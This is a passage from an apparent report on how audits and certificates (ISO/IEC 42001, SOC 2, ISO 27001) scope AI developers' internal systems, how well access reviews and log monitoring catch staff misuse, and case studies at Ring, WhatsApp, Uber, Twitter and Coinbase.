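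ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI systems. Like ISO 27001, it requires a scope statement (clause 4.3) and a Statement of Applicability (clause 6.1.3). Its controls are more relevant to internal use of AI models than those in ISO 27001. Some cover the organisation's own use of AI systems, and one covers event logs, which the organisation should keep at least while a system is in use. A developer that included its staff's use of unreleased models in the scope would have to apply these controls to that use or justify leaving them out. But it could also limit the scope to the AI systems it provides to customers and still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

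Many companies list their certificates on a "trust page", where customers can also request reports. Someone reading such a page from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI should check the full scope wording and the dates as well as the name of the standard, and whether the scope mentions research clusters, unreleased models or use by staff. The scope can differ between developers, and between two certificates held by the same developer.

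The wording of a scope may be ambiguous. If a certificate covers "the development and operation" of a chat product, "development" might mean writing the product's software, or it might also include training the underlying model. To find out, a reader would have to ask the developer or get the Statement of Applicability. A scope that names only products is not evidence of how well or badly the developer controls internal use, because a developer can have strong controls that no outside auditor has examined.

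### The argument over chosen scope

The usual defence is that these reports exist for customers, who need assurance about what they buy. Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at the audit firm 360 Advanced, tells Silver and Lazzarotti on *We Get Privacy*, a law firm's podcast, that the reports are for any vendor that handles customer data, typically one that sells to other businesses. His own firm hires a competitor to examine it every year. He sells these examinations, so he has an interest in their reputation, but his account fits the AICPA's rules on who they are for.

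Cost is another reason. Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* notes that an examination often takes significant time and resources, and it advises companies to reconsider their scope to make the report more useful to readers. A small company can start with one product and add others later. If every report had to cover the whole company, some companies would probably go without one, and others would have their auditors spread the same hours over more systems.

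Both arguments work best when a failure would hurt the company's own customers. A bank that worries about a supplier's analytics database can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier includes the database in its audit. But if an engineer at an AI developer uses an unreleased model to attack a hospital, the hospital may not be a customer, and the developer's customers have little reason to pay for an audit that would protect it.

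The other objection is that people read the badge as covering the whole company. *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, an essay by a chief information security officer, traces this to SAS 70, the standard that preceded SOC 2. The AICPA issued SAS 70 in 1992 for reports on controls that could affect customers' financial statements. Companies began advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified" for security, although no such certification existed and each provider chose the controls its auditor examined. SOC 2 added set criteria and a written assertion by management, but the company still draws the boundary and picks the auditor. According to the essay, this gives companies an incentive to favour controls that produce good evidence, and buyers often check only whether a report exists.

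The essay draws on conversations with other security chiefs, so it doesn't show how often buyers make this mistake. But the mistake is easy to make. Only people who know the system may use a SOC 2 report, so the general public sees a logo at the bottom of a website that doesn't show which systems the audit covered. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO's standard for certifiers, a certified client mustn't imply that its certificate covers activities outside the scope, and the certifier must act if it does. A logo alone doesn't clearly break that rule, and the certifier would be enforcing it against a paying client.

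The AICPA is trying to improve the quality of SOC 2 work through peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's engagements. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the effort to the growing volume of these reports. Peer review may catch an auditor who skipped tests, but it's unlikely to do much about narrow scope, because an auditor can examine one small system and still do the work well.

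A SOC for Cybersecurity examination generally covers the whole organisation, and anyone may read the report. But the *Comparison* notes that its scope, too, may be narrowed to a specific system, business unit or function.

### The drafts of October and November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the AICPA asked for comments on a revision of the description criteria, as O'Bannon reported. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secureframe, mentions the revision but gives no details, so the revision's effect on what companies disclose about their system boundaries is uncertain.

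The current description criteria mainly cover what is inside the system boundary. Management must also identify any trust services criterion it considers irrelevant to the system and explain why, but it has no general duty to list the products and systems it left out. If the AICPA added that duty, an AI developer's customers could read in the report that the auditor never looked at the research cluster, which would make the SOC 2 badge harder to misread. The cluster would still be outside the examination, because the description criteria govern what management must disclose about a system, not which system it must choose.

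According to Fitzgerald, the October draft of the Trust Services Criteria would cut the criteria from 61 to 50 and the common criteria from 33 to 20. It would keep the five categories, with only security compulsory, so management would still choose whether to include the other four.

The October draft would do more about suppliers. Its new vendor management criterion has a point of focus on assessing suppliers such as cloud providers, whether the report includes them or carves them out. Another concerns third-party components, which the AICPA defines broadly enough to include AI models. An auditor examining the bank's chatbot supplier would then have a clearer basis for asking how the supplier evaluated the AI developer's model. The supplier would probably answer with the developer's SOC 2 report, whose scope the developer chose.

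One of the new points of focus on access controls deals with AI tools that staff use without the company's approval. An AI developer's own unreleased model wouldn't normally count, because the developer has approved its use.

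## Does a completed access review show that the access was justified?

A completed access review shows that a named person confirmed an access list by a certain date. It is only weak evidence that the people on the list needed their access, because reviewers often know too little to judge and find it much easier to approve access than to remove it.

### What the reviewer sees

The owner of the support tool has a fairly easy job, because he only has to check 300 logins to one tool he knows well. Many reviewers are department heads who have to confirm everything their staff can do in every system the company runs. EY's *How effective IAM builds trust and consistency in SOC reporting* says some organisations have hundreds of key systems with potentially thousands of permissions. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes large organisations where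 hundreds of reviewers share the work of checking a six-figure number of permissions. If 300 reviewers split 150,000 permissions evenly, each gets 500, which would take a full working day at one minute per permission.

A reviewer might see an employee's name, a permission called "CRM_SUPP_RW_02", and buttons to approve or remove it. The reviewer has to know what the permission allows and whether the employee's current work requires it. Permissions often have unhelpful names and no proper description, and the person who understands them may work in another department. Some employees also have unusual access for a good reason that the list doesn't show, such as covering for a colleague on leave.

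Managers tend not to see access reviews as their real job, so companies struggle to get them finished. Baumer and colleagues note that reviews are usually required only once a year, but some companies run them quarterly, hoping to avoid failing for lack of participation.

### Why approving is easier

A reviewer who is unsure about a permission risks more by removing it than by approving it. If she wrongly removes it, the employee can't do part of his job the next morning, and everyone knows whose decision it was. Probably nothing happens if she wrongly approves it, and whoever approved it last year is equally to blame. Groll (2025), in his doctoral dissertation *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, lists the number of decisions and missing information as further causes of mistakes. He warns that a "false sense of security" could emerge if nobody checks how carefully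 reviewers work.

Companies can try to make approval harder. One expert told Baumer and colleagues that his organisation required reviewers to write a note for each permission, and that one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

An owner who approves every login can also get a better audit result than one who rejects some. In the earlier SOC 2 example, administrators could be late in disabling a login only because the owner had rejected some. If he had approved all 300, the auditor would have recorded no exception. EY analysed nearly 4,000 SOC reports that supported its clients' 2024 and 2025 financial audits, and found that 41% of the exceptions in SOC 2 reports and 54% in SOC 1 reports related to system access. Those figures would not normally include a wrong approval that somebody signed on time.

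### Experiments with reviewers

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded from interviews that a reviewer has to understand the user, her job, her access rights and the history of the access policy. They designed an interface called AuthzMap to help reviewers do this and tested it against two commercial systems, with 340 participants and seven scenarios. Participants worked more efficiently with AuthzMap in five scenarios, but were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another, so AuthzMap mostly made people faster. Jaferian's related doctoral thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, reports the same gains but gives the number of participants as 430.

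Baumer and colleagues tested whether a preselected button in the review software affects reviewers' decisions. They asked 102 students in Germany, most of them studying business informatics or IT security, to play the head of a marketing department. Each student received a page describing the department's teams and their work, then decided whether to approve or remove each of 160 permissions, 80 of which were excessive. The software preselected "approve" for one group, "remove" for another and nothing for the third.

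| Preselected answer | Average time | Average number removed (80 were excessive) | Share of remaining permissions that were still excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% |
| Approve | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% |

Students removed more permissions when "remove" was the default, a statistically significant difference. But some of the extra removals were of access that staff needed, and none of the differences in decision quality between the groups was significant. With 34 people in each group, the experiment had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a moderate effect of the defaults on quality.

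About a fifth of the access that the students left in place was excessive, even though they had a page with the information they needed and did not risk angering a colleague by removing access. A real manager would usually have less information, but also more reason to be careful than a student whose only reward was a chance to win a €100 gift card. Two of the researchers work for Nexis, the company whose review software the students used, but their result on quality does not make the software look good.

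The time students took did not correlate significantly with the quality of their decisions, but the six who finished within six minutes averaged 77% on a combined measure of accuracy, compared with 91% for all students. Two students either approved everything or removed everything. An auditor could therefore use timestamps to catch the most careless reviewers, but not to tell a good half-hour review from a bad one.

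### Removal rates and fatigue

Baumer and colleagues report that in a case study by Groll, Kern and colleagues (*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, 2021), reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they looked at. Baumer and colleagues also asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%.

If both numbers applied to a company with 10,000 permissions, 2,280 would be excessive and the review would remove 120. Even if every removal were correct, about 95% of the excessive access would remain. But the 22.8% is an estimate by specialists who may mostly see organisations with problems, and the 1.2% comes from one case. A company that cleaned up its access three months ago should also have a low removal rate. A low rate is a useful warning, but an auditor can't judge a review by it without knowing how much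 access was excessive at the start.

That is hard to find out, because companies seldom have a usable record of who should have what access. Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, another dissertation, says reviews take considerable effort but have limited effect. Kern knows of no other research on how to tell afterwards whether review decisions were correct.

Most evidence that reviewers tire comes from other kinds of approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more likely to approve and the rest became less likely. The study's analysis of their comments suggests that the increase came more from habit than from reasonable trust in agents that kept doing good work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about AI agents and users'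 files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 the agent's actions went through automatically. Some users had switched off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds per session.

Access reviews happen a few times a year, so reviewers have longer to recover between them. But a manager could easily develop the same habit within a single review of 500 rows.

### Control weaknesses and breaches

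Access reviews might help even if reviewers make many poor decisions, for example by forcing companies to keep complete lists of who has access. If so, companies with better-audited controls ought to have fewer breaches. The available studies test audits or controls as a whole, so they provide little evidence about access reviews alone.

Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, matched 1,214 breaches, including hacking, lost laptops and misuse by insiders, to 524 US listed companies. The PCAOB first inspected different audit firms at different times, so Liu compared clients of firms it had already inspected with clients of firms it hadn't, looking at changes within each pairing of company and auditor. After their auditor's first inspection, clients were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach in a given year, a reduction of about 20%, though the result was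 significant only at the 10% level.

Liu also found fewer breaches among an auditor's other clients after one client had been breached, presumably because the auditor learned from it. The estimated effect was larger but no longer statistically significant under two stricter versions of that test. Having a risk or technology committee on the board was not significantly associated with breaches either. In the version published in *Management Science*, Liu (2025) acknowledges that the study can't observe companies' internal control procedures, so access reviews may or may not have contributed to the reduction.

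Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, compared publicly reported breaches with companies' Sarbanes-Oxley assessments. An adverse section 404 result was associated with about 8.5% more breaches, but managers' reports of material weaknesses added no information. Westland also estimated a 2.88% reduction in breaches when controls were effective under section 302, which requires executives to certify their company's reports.

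Adverse section 404 decisions accompanied every credit card breach but only about 33% of insider breaches, the kind closest to staff misusing their access. Auditors had called the controls effective in 88% of breaches involving portable devices. The insider rate could still be well above the rate at companies without breaches, so it doesn't prove that the audits were useless. But in about two thirds of insider cases, a reader of the audit opinion would have had no warning.

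Compliance Week describes a fraud study with a similar pattern. Fraud was later discovered 80% to 90% more often at companies with reported material weaknesses than at companies in general, but auditors had reported such weaknesses before only about 30% of the 127 frauds in the sample.

### Selection, and the evidence on certificates

Companies that get certified or hire expensive auditors differ from those that don't, which makes simple comparisons unreliable. They may have more money for security, or customers who insist on it, and might have had fewer breaches even without the certificate. The bias can also make them look worse, because large companies attract more attackers and companies with good logs discover breaches that careless ones miss. In Liu's data, larger companies had more breaches, while clients of the four biggest audit firms had fewer. Liu warns that the second result could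 reflect the kind of company that hires those firms. The staggered inspections help address this selection problem because a company didn't choose when the PCAOB would inspect its auditor.

Evidence on ISO 27001 is more limited. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* covers 111 certification announcements and reports a positive, statistically significant share price reaction. This shows that investors liked the news, but they may have expected certification to bring new customers rather than better security.

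PECB, which is in the certification business, makes a stronger claim in the title of its *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence that certification prevents breaches. If 5% of the companies at risk had a certificate and certificates made no difference, there would still be about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the 20 largest breaches hit a certified company.

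### What would make a review informative

A company could give reviewers the date on which each employee last used each permission. A manager who can't decipher "CRM_SUPP_RW_02" can still see if nobody has used it for a year. The engineer who moved to billing would stand out if she had stopped using the support tool. Kern's dissertation includes a paper that describes transaction logs as an under-used source of data for access control. Recent use is a poor guide to whether access is proper, though, because an employee who looks up her former husband also counts as a recent user. Some emergency access is legitimate even if nobody has used it.

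Companies can also record a purpose when they grant access, such as "handles refunds for Nordic customers until June", which gives the reviewer a specific claim to check. Experts told Baumer and colleagues that requiring a reason for confirming high-risk access makes reviewers think harder, but also annoys them. As the question marks show, requiring reasons only works if somebody reads them.

The same experts favored small batches, which they expected to reduce mistakes and make exceptional cases easier to spot. A good batch groups people with something in common, such as everyone who changed jobs that quarter. In the experiment, students who took longer also reported more frustration, which is some reason to keep reviews short.

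Removal by default has the weakest support as a way to improve decisions, given the experiment. Four of the ten experts also doubted that preselected answers would satisfy compliance rules. In a stronger version, access expires on a fixed date unless somebody asks for it again. This avoids the preselected button and makes the person who wants access justify it, though a manager could approve renewals just as carelessly.

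Neither the Trust Services Criteria nor the ISO 27001 control on access rights requires any of these features, so SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors would normally test for last-use data or stated purposes only if the company had promised to include them. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor has more reason to ask whether a reviewer could have noticed a mistake, but only for access that could affect the financial statements.

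Reviewers' decisions are much easier to audit if the company's control sets criteria for them. Suppose the control says that the owner removes every login unused for 90 days unless he records an emergency purpose. The auditor can then test the owner's decisions, as well as check for his signature, by looking up when each approved login was last used. Any login that had been idle for 90 days with no recorded emergency purpose counts as an exception.

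With a senior manager's permission, she could also test him by adding ten dummy entries to the list, for people who left the company or never had a reason to use the tool, and counting how many he removes. If he approves seven of them, his signature is poor evidence that the other 300 people need their access.

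## What happened when staff misused internal tools at audited companies?

Five public cases, at Ring, WhatsApp, Uber, Twitter and Coinbase, give a fair idea of how staff access goes wrong and how outsiders learn of it. They are less informative about audits. Twitter, Coinbase and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, were listed companies at the time, so each had to have a Sarbanes-Oxley audit. Ring became part of a listed company when Amazon bought it in 2018, and Uber was still private. Some of these companies may well have held a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, but it is unclear whether any of those covered the tool involved. We can still ask which of the usual audit tests would have found the problem if an auditor had applied them to that tool.

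Many of the facts are allegations. Ring and Uber settled with a regulator before any trial, and the WhatsApp case is still in court.

### Ring: every employee could watch every video

Ring sells internet-connected doorbells and cameras, and many customers put the cameras in bedrooms or use them as baby monitors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company in 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's videos until September 2017, and let them download the videos without restriction until July 2017. A customer service agent could therefore watch videos from thousands of customers who had never asked for help.

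Between June and August 2017, a Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom", often for an hour or more a day. No software detected this, but a colleague found out and told her supervisor, who at first said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not escalate the report until noticing that the man viewed only videos of "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed some of his activity and fired him, so it evidently had some record of what he had done.

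An access review wouldn't have helped that summer, because Ring's rule gave everyone access. A SOC 2 auditor could have objected to the rule itself, because companies are supposed to consider least privilege under criterion CC6.3, and this design seems hard to reconcile with that. A simple log review would also have caught him. Unlike the engineer with five improper sessions in a million, he would probably have been near the top of a weekly count of videos viewed per employee.

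Ring tightened access in steps. From September 2017 customer service agents needed the customer's consent, and from February 2018 engineers needed a business reason. The FTC describes further incidents in this period:

- In January 2018, an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings.
- In May 2018, an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband.
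- Between March 2018 and September 2019, according to a whistleblower, an employee gave Ring devices to a number of people and watched their videos without their knowledge. Ring learned of this in August 2020, almost a year after he had left.

The May 2018 incident resembles the hypothetical case of the support engineer and her former husband, which no access list would have revealed.

In February 2019 Ring began requiring the customer's consent before most staff could open a private video. This was probably the most useful change for auditors, because they can compare each viewing with a recorded consent.

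An outside security firm carried out penetration tests on Ring and warned that customers could choose passwords like "abcd1234", but that problem is separate from what staff could see. Amazon's Sarbanes-Oxley auditor would normally have left Ring's videos out of scope.

Amazon settled the FTC's allegations for $5.8 million, according to CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges*. Ring denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years earlier.

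### WhatsApp: a lawsuit about 1,500 engineers

Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued Meta in September 2025 for firing him after he reported security failures. His complaint, reproduced in Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025), describes a test he ran with Meta's central security team in September 2021. He alleges that the test found that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy or steal it without leaving an audit trail. He also alleges that WhatsApp had no full list of the data it held or the systems that stored it, and no way to monitor who accessed the data.

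Baig also alleges that between 20,000 and 65,000 employees could open some tables containing WhatsApp data in the data warehouse that Meta's staff use for analysis, although Meta had told the Irish privacy regulator that technical controls prevented such access. If 65,000 people did have access, a proper review of the list would have been impractical, because one person spending a minute on each name would need about 135 working days.

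These allegations are about what staff could do. If they are true, it would also be very difficult to find out whether anyone did it. Ring could review some of its employee's activity after a colleague reported him, but a company without an audit trail would have nothing to check. An auditor testing log review there would have no log to sample and would have to treat that as a failure in the control's design.

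Meta disputes Baig's account. A WhatsApp spokesman told CyberScoop that Baig was a software engineering manager and never head of security, and that the Department of Labor had cleared the company over his firing. The company supplied an April 2025 letter that dismissed Baig's complaint to the department but allowed him to appeal. Baig maintains that the department had not reached a final decision when he went to court.

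In March 2026 a magistrate judge dismissed Baig's case but left him free to try again (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). In September a judge let some of his claims go ahead (Berg, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*, 2026). On 27 November a judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim in his third amended complaint (Eslinger, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*, 2026).

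None of these rulings establishes that the allegations are true. If Baig won at trial, that still might not settle how many engineers had access, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting certain violations, even if they are mistaken.

Baig argues that the failures also amounted to undisclosed weaknesses in Meta's internal controls under section 404. That is hard to argue if the data has no effect on Meta's financial statements, because section 404 covers controls over financial reporting. Meta was also under a 2020 FTC privacy order that provided for outside assessments.

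### Uber: a promise to monitor

In November 2014, journalists reported that Uber had an internal tool called "God View", which displayed riders' personal information on an aerial map. Other reports alleged that employees had looked at customer data improperly. On the day of the God View story, Uber said that its policy prohibited employees from accessing rider or driver data except for a few legitimate business purposes, and that specialists "closely monitored and audited" access continually.

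The audits in that statement were checks by Uber's own staff, and according to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, they didn't last long. Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014, but it was not designed or staffed to keep up with thousands of employees and temporary workers. Uber stopped using it around August 2015 and began building another. From then until May 2016, Uber was slow to follow up alerts about possible misuse. For roughly the first six months of that period, it monitored access only to the accounts of prominent internal users, such as its own executives. Staff could look up anyone else unnoticed unless a colleague reported them.

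The FTC called Uber's promise deceptive. If Uber had commissioned a SOC 2 report covering rider data, the auditor would also have measured Uber's controls against that promise.

The result would have depended heavily on the dates and on the auditor's choice of test. A Type 1 report dated January 2015 could have described a new monitoring system without revealing that it was too small for the job. A Type 2 report covering the second half of 2015 would have included the months in which Uber neglected its alerts, and a sample of 25 alerts would very probably have included some that Uber handled late. But an auditor who sampled only alerts could have missed the more serious failure, which was that ordinary riders' accounts generated no alerts in those months. To find it, the auditor would have had to ask which accounts the software monitored.

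Uber had a related problem with the online storage for its database backups. Until about September 2014, engineers and programs could all use a single access key with full administrative rights. Because the key was shared, even a complete log would have been poor evidence of which engineer had opened a file. In May 2014, an intruder got in with full administrative rights after an engineer posted a key publicly.

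After Uber settled with the FTC in 2017, it emerged that the company had suffered another breach in 2016, while the FTC was investigating its security, and had not told the agency for a year. The FTC (2018) then proposed a revised settlement. The FTC names no audit report or certificate in its complaint. It alleges that Uber had no written information security programme until about September 2014, which would have left an ISO 27001 auditor very little to audit before then.

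### Twitter: outsiders with employees' logins

The July 2020 attack on Twitter shows how much damage a person can do with an employee's access, although it began with outsiders and so isn't a case of staff misconduct. Hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department and persuaded four of them to hand over their login details, according to FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms*, which summarizes a report by New York's Department of Financial Services. The hackers then took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and others.

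The department, quoted by IT World Canada, found that Twitter's internal tools allowed the hackers to take over any user's account. They used famous accounts to promise to double any bitcoin people sent them. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* reports that they took in more than $118,000 and that a 17-year-old led the group. The attack was public from the start because the false messages appeared on some of the most widely read accounts in the world.

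An access review could have left attackers fewer employees with these tools to target by phone. But if the four employees needed their access, even a perfect review would have left it in place. The logs would also have shown the names of employees who were allowed to use the tools. Preventive controls would have been more useful. For example, Twitter could have required a second employee to approve any change to a prominent account, or a sign-in method that didn't rely on anything an employee could reveal over the phone.

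Twitter had more outside scrutiny than most companies because a 2011 settlement with the FTC required an independent assessor to examine its security programme every two years. Its Sarbanes-Oxley auditor would have had little reason to test a tool for managing users' accounts. It is unclear whether the assessor tested the account tools or, if so, what the results were.

New York's Department of Financial Services proposed that the government designate large social media companies as "systemically important" and regulate them as such, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020).

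### Coinbase: monitoring that caught the staff

Of the five companies, only Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, says its own monitoring found the misuse. In May 2025, someone emailed Coinbase claiming to have customers' data and demanding money to keep it private. Coinbase told the SEC, in a filing that the website Thrunt reproduces, that this person appeared to have paid several support workers outside the United States to collect the data from internal systems they needed to access for their jobs. Coinbase also said that its security monitoring had independently detected staff opening data without a business need "in the previous months", and that the company had dismissed them immediately.

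Coinbase (2025) said the workers had copied data for less than 1% of its monthly transacting users. It refused to pay the $20 million ransom, offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending money to the criminals. Its chief security officer told Fortune (2025) that the support agents had all worked in India and that the company was pressing criminal charges.

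An access review couldn't have caught the Coinbase support agents, because they needed the support tool for their work. Coinbase apparently had a working check on which records they opened.

But the monitoring didn't stop the data from leaving. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the cryptocurrency industry, cites a Bloomberg report that the hackers had near-constant access to some of the company's data. She also notes that Coinbase knew of suspicious access as early as January, and that some security researchers dispute its account of the timing. Coinbase may have caught and dismissed agents one at a time while the criminals recruited others, or its monitoring may have caught only some of them. Coinbase's filing is evidence that its monitoring detected misuse, but it doesn't show how much the monitoring missed.

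Coinbase has an interest in saying that its controls worked. But the statement also exposed it to criticism for having known about the problem for months, and a false statement in an SEC filing would be risky.

Suppose an auditor had tested Coinbase's log review for the first quarter of 2025. She might have sampled the alerts about support agents and found that analysts investigated each one promptly and that the company dismissed the people responsible. Her report could have been accurate and contained no exceptions, even though criminals were buying customers' data that quarter. To find the larger problem, she would have had to ask why so many alerts concerned the same group of workers, or how many improper lookups had raised no alert.

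### The causes compared

| Case | Who could use the tool | What went wrong | How it came to light | Outside audit of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2017 | All employees and hundreds of contractors | An employee watched recordings of at least 81 women | A colleague reported him | Not established |
| WhatsApp, from 2021 (alleged) | About 1,500 engineers | Engineers could copy user data without a trace | An internal security test, then a lawsuit | Not established; normally outside a Sarbanes-Oxley audit |
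| Uber, 2014 to 2016 | Number not stated | Uber stopped monitoring most accounts | News reports, then an FTC investigation | Not established; the FTC names none |
| Twitter, 2020 | Staff who managed accounts | Hackers used four employees' logins | The hackers posted publicly | Not established; biennial security assessments under an FTC order |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Support agents who needed it | Criminals paid agents to copy data | Company monitoring, then a ransom demand | Not established; normally outside a Sarbanes-Oxley audit |

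Excessive access is the easiest cause for an auditor to find, because she can count the people who have access and compare their rights with their jobs. It was the main failure at Ring in 2017 and, if Baig is right, at WhatsApp. Removing needless access also reduces the damage from every other cause. Limiting Ring's videos to the few people who needed them might have prevented the employee who watched the 81 women from ever starting, along with some of the people whose misconduct nobody discovered.

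Uber's software raised alerts that nobody dealt with promptly. Ring had at least some record of its employee's viewing, but nobody looked at it until a colleague complained. If the tool is within the audit's scope, an auditor can find this sort of neglect by asking for evidence that someone reviews the records. She also needs to ask which accounts are monitored, since a team that watches only the executives' accounts can still clear its alerts on time.

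Coinbase's agents needed their access to do their jobs, and the Ring employee who passed on information about a customer's videos may have too. To detect misuse in such cases, the company has to compare each use with an independent record of its purpose, such as a customer's request for help or the consent that Ring later required. At Coinbase, an agent who opened the records of customers who had never contacted support would have stood out, but one who copied only the records of customers he was helping would have been much harder to catch.

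Detecting misuse can also depend on colleagues reporting it. The FTC attributes the discovery of the Ring incidents to the "good fortune" of employees who came forward, although Ring had given them no security training. For some months, Uber checked access to an ordinary customer's data only if a colleague reported it. An auditor cannot learn from an access list or a sample of alerts whether staff would report a colleague, or whether a supervisor would believe them.

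### Misuse that never becomes public

Successful log review seldom leaves a public record, so these cases don't show that controls usually fail. A company that catches an employee looking up a neighbour will typically dismiss him without announcing it, and a lawsuit seldom follows. Regulators investigate, and journalists write about, companies whose controls seem to have failed.

Coinbase dismissed agents for improper access months before May 2025, but published its account only after a ransom demand. Without that demand, the public might never have heard that the company's monitoring had caught anyone.

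The size of this bias could be large. Suppose four out of five published cases of misuse are ones that the company's controls missed. Let c be the share of all cases that the controls catch, and let r be how many times more likely a missed case is to become public than a caught one. The ratio of missed to caught cases among the published ones is then

r × (1 − c) / c = 4.

If missed and caught cases are equally likely to become public (r = 1), the controls catch 20% of misuse. If missed cases are twelve times as likely to become public (r = 12), the controls catch 75%. Both figures are consistent with the published record, and nobody has a good estimate of r.

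The bias can also run the other way, because some cases are never discovered. The FTC argues that Ring has "no idea" how many times staff improperly viewed videos before February 2019, because it had no basic monitoring, and that numerous other incidents very probably went undetected. A company with no logs would have few known cases and might look better than Coinbase. So the number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of how well it controls its staff.

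Unlike the public, an auditor can ask to see cases that the company kept quiet. She could ask for a list of every employee the company disciplined for misusing its systems over the past two years and find out how each case began. If monitoring started twelve of fifteen investigations, the log review is finding real misuse, but if all fifteen started with a tip from a colleague or a complaint from a customer, it is probably adding little, even if analysts close every alert on time.

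## Can continuous monitoring and compliance software do better than a periodic audit?

Software can check every login at a company every hour, while an auditor might check a few dozen once a year. It is therefore better for any checks that need only stored data, such as whether a login still works after its owner has left. But it can't tell whether somebody had a good reason to open a record. And because the company usually runs the software, outsiders still need someone else to check that it works.

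### AT&T's billing system

By the late 1980s, internal auditors at AT&T had to check large computer systems that left little paper to inspect. AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, built them a tool and described it in *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989). The best-known account is *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018), a reprint of a 1991 paper.

*The CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes how the tool sent copies of a system's management reports over a network to a separate audit workstation. For a billing system, software on the workstation extracted figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors, and the total amount billed. It compared each figure with a standard and checked that the figures agreed with each other. For example, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received,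 less those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices being held back.

If a figure was abnormal, the software raised an alarm at one of four levels. The lowest level was for faults in the audit tool itself. The second alerted the staff who ran the system, the third alerted an auditor, and the highest warned senior managers of a crisis. The software could run every day the tests that auditors would normally do once a year.

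The team tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. Vasarhelyi thought this kind of audit probably cost more to start than a traditional one, because the auditors first had to describe the whole system in detail. He also doubted that most organisations had the data and experience to decide how large a deviation should trigger an alarm.

Today's products apply the same idea to staff access. They connect to a company's personnel records, sign-on system and logs and compare the data with a list of rules.

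### A 24-hour rule for leavers

Suppose a company requires every account to be deactivated within 24 hours of its owner leaving. The software needs a list from the personnel system of who has left and when, and a list of accounts from the sign-on system, showing who owns each one and whether it is active. Every hour, it checks for anyone who left more than 24 hours ago and still has an active account, and alerts the security team if it finds one.

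If 200 people left in a year and administrators disabled ten of their accounts late, a random sample of 25 leavers would miss all ten about a quarter of the time. The software would find all ten, each within an hour of the deadline, while someone could still disable the account. With the sign-in log, it could also check whether anyone had used the accounts after their owners left.

These hypothetical cases show how the rule can go wrong.

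| What happens | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A salesman leaves at 5 p.m. on Friday, and his login works until 9 a.m. on Monday | Sends an alert on Saturday evening | Correct |
| The personnel department records a resignation nine days late | Sends an alert when the record arrives | Eight days late |
| An employee moves to a foreign subsidiary, and the personnel system lists her as a leaver | Sends an alert | False alarm |
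| A contractor finishes his project, but was never in the personnel system | Nothing | Missed |
| A leaver has a separate password for a support tool that isn't connected to the sign-on system | Nothing | Missed |
| A leaver knows the password of an account that a program uses | Nothing, because the account has no human owner | Missed |
| An engineer copies the customer list on her last afternoon and loses her login on time | Nothing | The company kept its rule but lost its list |

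The company could prevent most of these errors with better data, but not the last one, because the rule only compares the time she left with the time her login stopped working. The support engineer who looked up her former husband would also pass the rule, since she was still employed.

The company could add a rule that flags any record opened without a matching customer request. But an engineer might open a record for a good reason that the software can't detect, such as checking that yesterday's repair worked. Someone has to ask her why she opened it and decide whether to believe her. At a large company, there may be hundreds of these questions a week, and the staff may fall behind, as they did at Uber.

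A rule for job changes is also harder to write than the one for leavers. For the software to catch the engineer who moved to billing, somebody has to decide which jobs need which access and allow for exceptions, such as a billing employee who helps the support team at Christmas.

### Monitoring by the company and auditing by an outsider

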